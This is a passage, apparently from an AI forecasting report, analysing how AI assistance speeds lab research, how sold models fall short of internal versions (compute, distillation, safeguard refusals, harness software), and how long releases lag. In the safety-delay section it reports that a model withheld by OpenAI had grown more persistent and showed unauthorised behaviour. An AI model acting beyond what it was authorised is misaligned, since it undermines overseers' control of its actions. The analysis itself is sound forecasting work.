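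METR's conclusions give Anthropic's account some support. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in the acceleration of late 2025 than they did by the following October. This finding doesn't identify the factors, but it is consistent with a jump that began with human research.

Forecasters can account for discoveries they can't see because the trend since 2024 already includes the gains from many earlier ones. Adding a separate allowance for ordinary discoveries would count them twice. Only an unusually large discovery, or an unusually long gap between discoveries, should move a laboratory away from its trend.

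### AI's help with the research

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. It was arguing only that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, which is the threshold set in its safety policy. AI could have contributed a good deal without reaching that threshold.

The interviews with Anthropic's researchers are the strongest reason, if one trusts them. Anthropic also pointed out that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would have come from the models that helped build it, not from Mythos Preview itself. That is a fair defence of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier models helped.

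Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had only carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims. An outside partner's test was more favourable. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that this work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week, but noted that the answers were unusually easy to check.

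Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would not make progress four times as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed.

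A simple formula shows what this implies. If staff work s times as fast, suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of s^β. A β of 1 would mean that the whole gain reaches the models, and a β of 0 that none of it does. Anthropic's estimate gives

40^β = 2, so β = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

With β at 0.19, a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If β were 0.4, the same gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.74, and a gain of less than sixfold would double the rate of progress.

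Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explores a similar limit in an analysis that some of his colleagues disagree with. If coding gets faster but the work around it doesn't, the other work eventually limits the overall pace. For example, if coding takes half of an employee's time, making it instantaneous would at most double their output, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before.

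By October 2026 the staff estimates had risen a long way. According to The Indian Express, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The formula turns these estimates into rates of progress:

| Model in use | Reported productivity | Speed of progress if β = 0.19 | Speed of progress if β = 0.4 |
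|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Best internal model, October | about 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

METR's assessment offers a rough check. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

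Reaching 1.74 with a 12-fold gain in productivity implies a β of 0.22, close to Anthropic's original value. But researchers built the models tested in October over the preceding months, with less capable assistants. If the average gain during that work was fourfold, β is 0.4. The true value may be outside this range, because the October figures came from informal Slack polls and METR considered them very weak evidence. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

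These results still change the outlook from April. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. AI still mostly assisted human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

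A faster rate of progress would change a forecast considerably. At its old rate of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's internal frontier would gain 12 points on the company's own index in 11 months. At 1.9 times that rate, METR's central estimate from the index, it would gain 24, a difference of about ten months of progress at the old rate. Another doubling of staff productivity would add less, raising the rate by only 14% if β is 0.19 and 32% if it is 0.4.

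METR's figure could be too high or too low. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further if AI takes over more of the research. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models.

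Public scores are also evidence against applying Anthropic's rate to the whole industry. Epoch AI's trend line was at 152.4 in early October 2025. If internal progress had become 1.9 times as fast then, and the speedup had reached customers four months later, the public frontier would have been at about 173 by 3 September 2026. A speedup of 1.4 times would have put it at about 168.5, and no speedup at about 165. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which fits a small speedup or none much better than a near doubling.

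OpenAI set that record in a year when its agents doubled the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they completed unaided. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that doubling the amount of automated work makes models improve twice as fast.

### Telling a jump from a new slope

A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same on the day a model comes out, but they soon lead to different forecasts. A jump of five points raises every later forecast by five points, while a doubling of the public rate adds another 14 points each year.

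The change in 2024 shows how long it can take to tell a faster trend from a single jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, still inside the 90% range of about 127 to 138 for older kinds of model. In December, o1 scored 142.7, above that range, but this could have been a single jump. The next record was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.6 in March 2025, almost exactly what the old slope predicts starting from o1. In April, o3 scored 147.1, clearly above the 144.8 that the old slope predicts. A cautious forecaster would have needed four record-setting models and seven months to recognize the faster trend. In practice it might have taken longer, because this check uses scores and a trend line that Epoch AI calculated later.

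Statistics give a similar answer. If n models come out Δ years apart and their scores typically differ from a straight line by s points, the standard error of the slope is

SE = s / (Δ · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

Record-setting reasoning models have come out 53 days apart on average, or 0.145 years, and their scores typically differ from Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points. A common rule treats a change as real if it is more than twice the standard error:

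| Models on the new line | Days from first to last | Standard error (points a year) | Smallest change that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 11.7 | 23 |
| 3 | 106 | 5.9 | 12 |
| 4 | 159 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 212 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Detecting a change from 6 to 14 points a year takes four models, as it did in 2025. Detecting a doubling from 14 to 28 takes three, the model that made the jump and two more. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase, from 14 to about 20, takes five. These are minimums because the formula treats the errors in different scores as independent, but a shortage of hard benchmarks can push all the newest scores in the same direction. One company also sets records less often than the whole industry.

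Anthropic may now have enough models to distinguish a lasting speedup from a single jump. Mythos 5 was consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old slope. Anthropic has since finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. thezvi argues that one jump at Mythos could still explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the newer models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7 times, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9 times. A return to the old slope would probably have lowered the estimate.

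The 1.9-times speedup does not by itself show whether the slope has changed, because it covers the whole year since October 2025 and so includes the jump. A 5.8-point jump halfway through a year, with the old slope before and after it, would look like a speedup of 1.4 to 1.6 times, depending on how the line is fitted. METR's 95% range starts at 1.5, so it overlaps with that range.

The newest model's distance from the old line is a better test. A model finished in mid-October would still be about 6 points above that line after a single jump, but about 13 points above it if the rate had doubled from Mythos Preview onwards. This 7-point difference is larger than the error in Mythos 5's score (about 4 points either way), so even one new score would be strong evidence.

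## How the version on sale differs from the internal one

To predict a product's ability, a forecaster has to subtract the product shortfall, S, from the forecast of internal ability. S is the ability lost between the internal version and the version on sale. The releases of 2025 and 2026 show that the same product can lose almost none of one skill and almost all of another.

### The steps between a model and a product

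The laboratory may spend less computing power on each answer. A reasoning model can work for longer before it answers, and it can also attempt the same question many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, six independent attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one correct answer. But something then has to pick out the correct attempt. Automatic tests can do this for code. For other questions, the system can choose the most common answer, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Extra computing power therefore helps some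 skills much more than others. A company serving millions of customers also can't afford hundreds of attempts at every question.

The laboratory may also sell a smaller model, which it can make by distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs. Ordinary text shows the small model only which token came next. The large model can supply a probability for every possible next token, and the small model then trains to reduce

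−Σ pᵢ · ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the large model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the small model's. If the large model gives one word 60% and another 30%, the small one learns that both are plausible. Alternatively, the large model writes out worked solutions and the small one trains on the text. Either way, the small model can come close to the large one on the kinds of work its training examples cover and fall well short elsewhere.

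Further training for general use makes a model more pleasant to talk to, faster, or better at handling images. It can also make the model somewhat worse at hard reasoning problems, because the laboratory is no longer training it only for those.

Filters block some requests outright. If they block a share q of a customer's tasks, the model solves a share s of the rest, and a weaker fallback model solves a share f of the blocked ones, then

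delivered score = (1 − q)·s + q·f

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks and its filters wrongly block 10% of all tasks at random. The customer would have 72% of tasks solved, or 78% if the blocked tasks go to a fallback that solves 60% of them.

The software around a model can make the product less capable than the bare model that the laboratory first tested or, with a good set of tools, more capable.

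### The two versions of o3

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of a large shortfall, because the same outside body, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tested both the version OpenAI demonstrated and the version it sold. In the foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the December results on 100 puzzles that are not public. OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the new scores at low and medium reasoning effort. The score at high effort comes from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published about six months after the demonstration:

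| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in December 2024 | 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 or $200 |
| Shown in December 2024 | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 or $20,000 |
| Sold from April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | not given |
| Sold from April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | not given |
| Sold from April 2025 | High effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |

A forecaster who used the cheaper December result to predict the product's score would have overestimated it by 15 to 35 points, depending on the effort setting.

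OpenAI never sold the demonstrated version, so it has no list price and estimates of its cost differ. It used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle with six attempts. ARC Prize now prices these at $80 per million, the rate for the later product o3-pro, which gives about $26 per puzzle. The older figure of $200 dates from when ARC Prize used o1-pro's price, and it implies about $600 per million tokens. The $20,000 estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next benchmark in the series, matches neither rate. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle, so on the lower estimate the demonstrated o3 cost five times as much as a person, while the product cost a tenth as much as a person.

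Some of the difference in scores comes from test settings. Raising the number of attempts from 6 to 1,024 added 12 points to the December version's score without any change to the model. Raising the effort setting from low to high added 20 points to the product's score. Technical failures also lowered the April scores. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, which lowered its score by at most seven points. At high effort, it returned 37 answers, too few for a usable score.

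OpenAI also confirmed that the product was a different model. It could handle images, which the demonstrated version could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses. OpenAI had trained the demonstrated version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but did not train the product on them directly. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points the training added.

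The o3-pro result suggests that computing power was not the whole explanation. At high effort, o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 a puzzle, slightly below the 60.8% that ordinary o3 scored at an eighth of the cost. If the product had lacked only computing power, spending eight times as much should have helped. The test is imperfect because the December version still used about six times as much computing power as o3-pro, when both are priced at the same rate. The 15-point gap between ordinary o3 and the December version's 75.7% is therefore probably due to both a weaker model for these puzzles and fewer attempts, but the published results can't settle how much each contributed.

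Customers waited a long time for the performance shown in the demonstration. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than seven months after the demonstration, and scored 65.7% at $0.51 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Grok 4, from the rival laboratory xAI, scored about 68% at about $1 per puzzle.

### The same gap in mathematics

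A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen claimed more than 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version in April. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Chen had specified "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou later said the company had tuned the product for real-world use and speed. Crouse (2025) adds in *OpenAI’s o3* that the set of problems had also changed. Because the model, the settings and the test all differed, the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

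Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, show that test settings alone could account for a gap of this size. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with access to a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. o3-mini was already on sale, so the 21-point difference did not come from a stronger unreleased version. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better surrounding software, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

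Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI is a fully independent judge of FrontierMath, and OpenAI is the less independent of the two. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. This is a reason to prefer outside tests, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

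Repeated attempts matter a great deal on these problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pools 127 runs of various models and counts a problem as solved if any run solved it, which gives 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports 29% as a record for a single product. The pooled figure is an upper limit, since a customer with 127 answers would still have to work out which was right. A company can also sell a setting that uses a lot of computing power if enough customers will pay for it, as Google did with Deep Think. The public version of Deep Think came from the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

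### A shortfall that can grow

The best controlled evidence on computing power comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit repeated answers. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, keeping the software and instructions the same, and added earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks.

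The larger token budgets raised scores substantially on hacking, FrontierMath, command-line tasks and a broad exam of expert knowledge, with weaker gains elsewhere. Splitting the tokens among separate attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools, and least on tasks where it has to build on its own earlier steps. Telling the model whether an answer was correct mattered most on the expert exam and on a set of software-repair tasks. Customers who don't yet know the answer can't give the model this feedback, as a company can in its internal tests.

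Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. So S grows if a laboratory tests its models with ever larger budgets while customers keep using small ones, and commercial models improve at the same rate as internal ones only while S stays constant. For example, if internal scores rose by 10 points a year and S by 2, products would improve by 8 points a year, and a forecast that held S fixed would be 2.5 points too high after 15 months. Falling prices counteract this by letting customers afford larger budgets.

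### One model with two sets of safeguards

Comparing Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, isolates the effect of safeguards. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions, according to the notes to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

A model that refuses more than half the questions would score below 50% even if it answered all the others correctly. A drug company may therefore be unable to use most of the model's ability, while a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet may notice no difference. OpenAI is a competitor and the tests it chose may favor its own model, but others can easily check the refusals.

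Published tables can hide this loss. OpenAI's table lists 28.4% for Fable 5 on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but according to a footnote, the score comes from Mythos. For Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 to answer whatever Fable refused, so the 58.1% score combines the two models' answers. A forecaster who takes either figure as a measure of Fable's own ability will underestimate the loss.

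GPT-6 Astra has a similar split within a single field, cybersecurity. Without its production safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks from known flaws. The version OpenAI launched in September 2026 will review code for security problems and patch them, but refuses to create even a demonstration attack. If the safeguards work as intended, it should score close to zero on ExploitBench. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

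This kind of shortfall can shrink without new training. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen some restrictions within weeks through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Someone forecasting Astra's usefulness to a security company therefore had to predict OpenAI's access rules, which capability trends don't cover.

### The same model with different software

Astra's results also show how much the surrounding software can add to a model's performance. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and rewards finishing them in few moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, compares two sets of software. The Standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next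 and condenses long sessions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard software at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

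Customers get close to the higher figure only if their software preserves the model's reasoning in the same way. OpenAI offers these features through its API, but a company whose tools are built to switch between suppliers may get a result closer to the Standard one. If the laboratory used simple software for its early internal tests, the product could score higher than the internal model did, which would make S negative. A forecaster has to run both versions with the same software to measure the shortfall properly.

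The two scores are easy to confuse when measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested with the Standard software. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain was 55.

OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort level. A customer who uses one setting for everything won't match those scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that a draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 before OpenAI raised the figure to almost 100%. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one.

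### How quickly cheaper models catch up

A company often sells a cheaper model that recovers most of a larger one's ability within weeks. Claude Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5, and OpenAI's table allows a comparison by skill:

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 17.4% | 26.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 44.5% | 52.6% |
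| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Software engineering | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 87.8% | 73.2% |

Opus 5 was one point ahead on a general index in the same table. A forecaster using only that index would wrongly conclude that the cheaper model had also caught up in mathematics.

The size of the mathematics gap is doubtful, though. Fortune found that OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's score in one row from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. That row appears to be FrontierMath, where Fable 5 is also listed at 87.8%. If Fable 5's true score were 78%, the gap would be 5 points instead of 15.

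Smaller models can beat larger ones released on the same day on some benchmarks. Crouse reports that o4-mini scored 15% to 19% on FrontierMath, well above o3. At medium effort, o4-mini trailed o3 by 11 points on ARC-AGI-1, and it cost less than a tenth as much per task on ARC-AGI-2. These results don't show how much of o4-mini's ability came from distillation and how much from training aimed at mathematics.

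Companies have since claimed faster catch-up. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Both companies are describing their own products, and "most work" allows for exceptions like the one Opus 5 had in mathematics. Cost per finished task also matters to buyers, because a setting or model that looks cheaper can end up costing more. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard software, Astra's cheapest run was at maximum effort.

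### What a fixed ability costs

Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely, partly because they measure different things. List prices fall slowly. Astra went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Willison, a software developer who tracks these releases, notes that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same prices. Fable 5.2 followed in November at $8 and $40, a 20% cut in the five months since Fable 5, or about 41% a year.

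The cost of a finished task can fall much faster. In April 2025, o3 at medium effort cost $2.52 per task on ARC-AGI-2 and scored 2.9%. About two months later, o3 at high effort cost $0.83 per task and scored 6.5%. Higher effort normally uses more tokens, so the price per token had probably fallen sharply. If the cost kept falling threefold every two months, it would fall by a factor of more than 700 in a year, so extrapolating from such a short comparison can be misleading.

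Prices also differ between suppliers at any one time. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 table, Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.25 a task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% for under 4 cents. An analyst who measured a price trend from the first model to the second would find a 34-fold fall for nearly the same score, even though both prices are from the same time. A forecaster can avoid this error by comparing the cheapest model that reaches a given score on one date with the cheapest that reaches it later.

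The o3 demonstration is a poor starting point for the same reason. GPT-5 solved 10 percentage points fewer of the puzzles, so much of the apparent fall in cost from o3's $26 a puzzle to GPT-5's $0.51 (51-fold, or 392-fold from $200) came from lower ability.

### A separate shortfall for each skill

A forecast can allow for these differences by applying the relation to one skill, k, at a time:

C_k(t) = I_k(t − L) − S_k

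The forecaster can estimate S_k by comparing the internal and commercial versions of the company's last release on the same test, with the same software and the same budget per answer. For skills that the company restricts, its access rules are a better guide than past scores.

Suppose that a laboratory's next model will solve 85% of the tasks in both a coding set and a hacking set. If the version on sale scores 2 points lower on coding and refuses every hacking task, its scores will be 83% and 0%. A forecast that subtracted the average shortfall of 43.5 points from both internal scores would predict 41.5% for each set, which is wrong by 41.5 points both times.

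## How long models take to ship, and why some never do

To measure the release lag, L, a forecaster needs the dates of a model's first internal use and its general sale. Companies rarely publish both dates, and some models never go on sale. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely a model is to ship and how long it will take.

### Dates for six models

| Model | First internal use or end of training | First announced | Limited access | General sale |
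|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Unknown | 14 March 2023 |
| o3 | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | Unknown | 16 April 2025, in a different version |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 |
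| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 14 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, day unknown |

OpenAI's system card gives the date GPT-4 finished training, which was about seven months before the model went on general sale. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 105 days (about three and a half months) before Fable 5 went on sale. The four months used in earlier examples is between these two figures.

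These figures measure time from different events. Staff can use an early version of a model before its training ends, so GPT-4's lag from first internal use may have been longer than seven months.

Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff the early version of Mythos, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. This was its first such review, but one day hardly matters to a forecast. Internal use and testing then took 42 days, up to the announcement. For the remaining 63 days, only selected partners had access.

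o3 went on sale 117 days after OpenAI demonstrated it. OpenAI must have had the model before the demonstration, so the time from internal model to sale was at least that long. The product was a different model from the one demonstrated, so strictly speaking, the demonstrated version never shipped.

Customers care more about when they can buy a given level of ability than about which model supplies it. A forecaster can measure the lag between the first internal model to reach that level and the first commercial model to match it. The lag for Mythos Preview was 105 days, although it never went on sale. For the demonstrated version of o3, the lag on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was more than seven months, because even GPT-5 scored lower in August 2025.

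### Counting models that have not shipped

The obvious way to estimate the lag is to average it over past products. This gives too short a lag, because the average leaves out every model that is still waiting. In this invented example, a laboratory has five internal models:

| Model | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| A | On sale after 2 months |
| B | On sale after 4 months |
| C | On sale after 6 months |
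| D | Unsold after 5 months |
| E | Unsold after 12 months |

The three products took 4 months on average to ship. D has already waited 5 months and E has waited 12, so their final lags are still unknown but will be longer than that.

Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier method for such cases. It takes each moment at which a model went on sale and asks what share of the models still waiting did so:

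share still unsold after t months = product of (1 − d/n) over all sale dates up to t

Here n is the number of models known to be waiting just before a sale date, and d is the number that went on sale on that date.

- At 2 months, one of five models went on sale, which leaves 4/5, or 80%.
- At 4 months, one of the remaining four did, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 6 months, only C and E count, because D has not yet been waiting that long. One of the two went on sale, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

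By this estimate, it takes 6 months for at least half of the laboratory's models to go on sale. The average for past products was 4 months.

The method assumes that the models still waiting have the same prospects as the others did at that age. This is wrong if the laboratory built E for research and will never sell it. The forecaster should then separate the two questions:

chance of being on sale within t months = π · F(t)

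where π is the share of models that ever go on sale and F(t) is the share of those that do so within t months. If only E is a research model, π is 4/5. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to the other four gives F(4) = 50% and F(6) = 100%, so the chance is 40% after 4 months and 80% after 6. It then stays at 80% however long anyone waits.

The bias is worst for recent models. Any model that entered internal use in the last three months and is already on sale took less than three months to ship. An analyst who looks only at this year's products can easily conclude that companies are shipping faster.

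Outsiders can't apply the method properly because they don't know how many models are waiting. Anthropic, for example, has publicly described only a few of its exploratory versions. Outsiders can instead estimate F from models that a company clearly meant to sell, and judge π separately for each model from the company's stated plans.

### The gap assumed in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. A supporting paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder" internally, meaning an AI system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

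Their data came from public models, so they had to allow for better internal ones. They assumed that companies' internal models would be 1.2 months ahead of public releases, with an 80% range of 0.25 to 6 months, and subtracted this gap from the forecast date. Someone forecasting commercial models from internal ones has to add the gap instead.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. Their range implies about a 20% chance of a gap longer than 105 days and about an 8% chance of one longer than seven months. Both lags that can be calculated from the table are therefore on the long side of their estimate.

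That doesn't make the estimate unreasonable, because it assumed no slowdown imposed by a government or by the lab itself. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview to partners. Without that period of restricted access, the lag for the Mythos models would have been 42 days, or 1.4 months, which is close to the assumed median. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have sold a safe version that early. Commercial forecasts need to include these slowdowns, since customers wait through them.

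Lifland and Jurkovic thought that growth in task length might be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for this was the difference between public and internal models. After an online critic objected, Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo agreed to remove that argument. Lifland also accepted that the number of values the team had set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast, though he still considered it the best available.

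A constant lag between internal and public models delays customers' access to new abilities but doesn't speed up growth. If the lag shrinks, public progress looks faster than internal progress. Suppose the typical lag fell from 7 months to 3.5 between GPT-4 and Fable 5. Customers saw that progress in 39 months, but it would have taken 42.5 months inside the laboratories, so the public trend would overstate the internal rate by about 9%.

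The choice of gap hardly mattered for the original forecast. Its ranges ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, and using a gap of 3.5 months instead of 1.2 would have moved its date by about two months. In a forecast of commercial models 15 months away, the same change lowers the expected score on the public capability index by 2.7 points, assuming the index keeps rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year.

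### Models that cost too much for what they add

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported that November that the model had done better than its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. The next Opus model came out in May 2025, almost 15 months after the previous one.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the company had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

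Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, which it released on the same day it previewed Behemoth. Some of Behemoth's ability therefore reached customers that day, although the large model itself has no release date. A forecaster who counts such a model as still waiting to ship will calculate an ever-longer lag, and has to work out instead what the company can transfer to a cheaper model.

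Insiders are well placed to predict this kind of cancellation. They know early in training whether the model is improving as the scaling law predicts, and they can estimate what each answer will cost. Outsiders usually learn of the cancellation only when the model misses its release date.

### Research versions

Axios reported that Anthropic never meant to sell Model 2, so its lag has no end date. By 1 December 2026 the model had been in internal use for at least 139 days, longer than the whole lag from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. Including those 139 days when calculating lags would wrongly make Anthropic look slow to ship.

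OpenAI's olympiad model is different because Acharya and Delaney's account implies that the company intended to sell that level of ability. It therefore belongs with the models that have yet to ship, at least until a product matches its ability.

Research versions of a model can attract attention long before customers get anything similar. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities behind the proof-checking system Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. The result shows what Anthropic has internally, but not when or whether a similar product will ship.

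### Safety tests and misuse

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. This was 75 days after it began rolling out the first Astra to selected organisations. GPT-6.1 Astra itself had not shipped, but its abilities may have been delayed by only about seven weeks, if GPT-6.2 Astra can do everything that the withheld version could.

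This kind of delay is hard to predict even for the laboratory, because the decisive tests come when the model is nearly finished. It also depends on the model's behaviour, which no capability index measures. A forecaster can only estimate the probability of such a delay from past releases, and few of those were at the current level of ability.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it feared what attackers could do with the model's cyber skills, although it called the model the best-behaved it had trained by essentially every measure it had. It gave partners that maintain important software access for defensive cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction, so a forecaster who had compared the policy with the test results would have expected a general release.

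According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that holding a model back from February to June had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. Companies have an incentive to end such delays as soon as their safeguards allow. The wait for the next model with the same dangerous skills could be shorter, because the company has already built the safeguards, or longer if the model's new skills defeat them.

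A high danger rating doesn't by itself prevent a model's commercial release. OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models despite giving them its Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Governments

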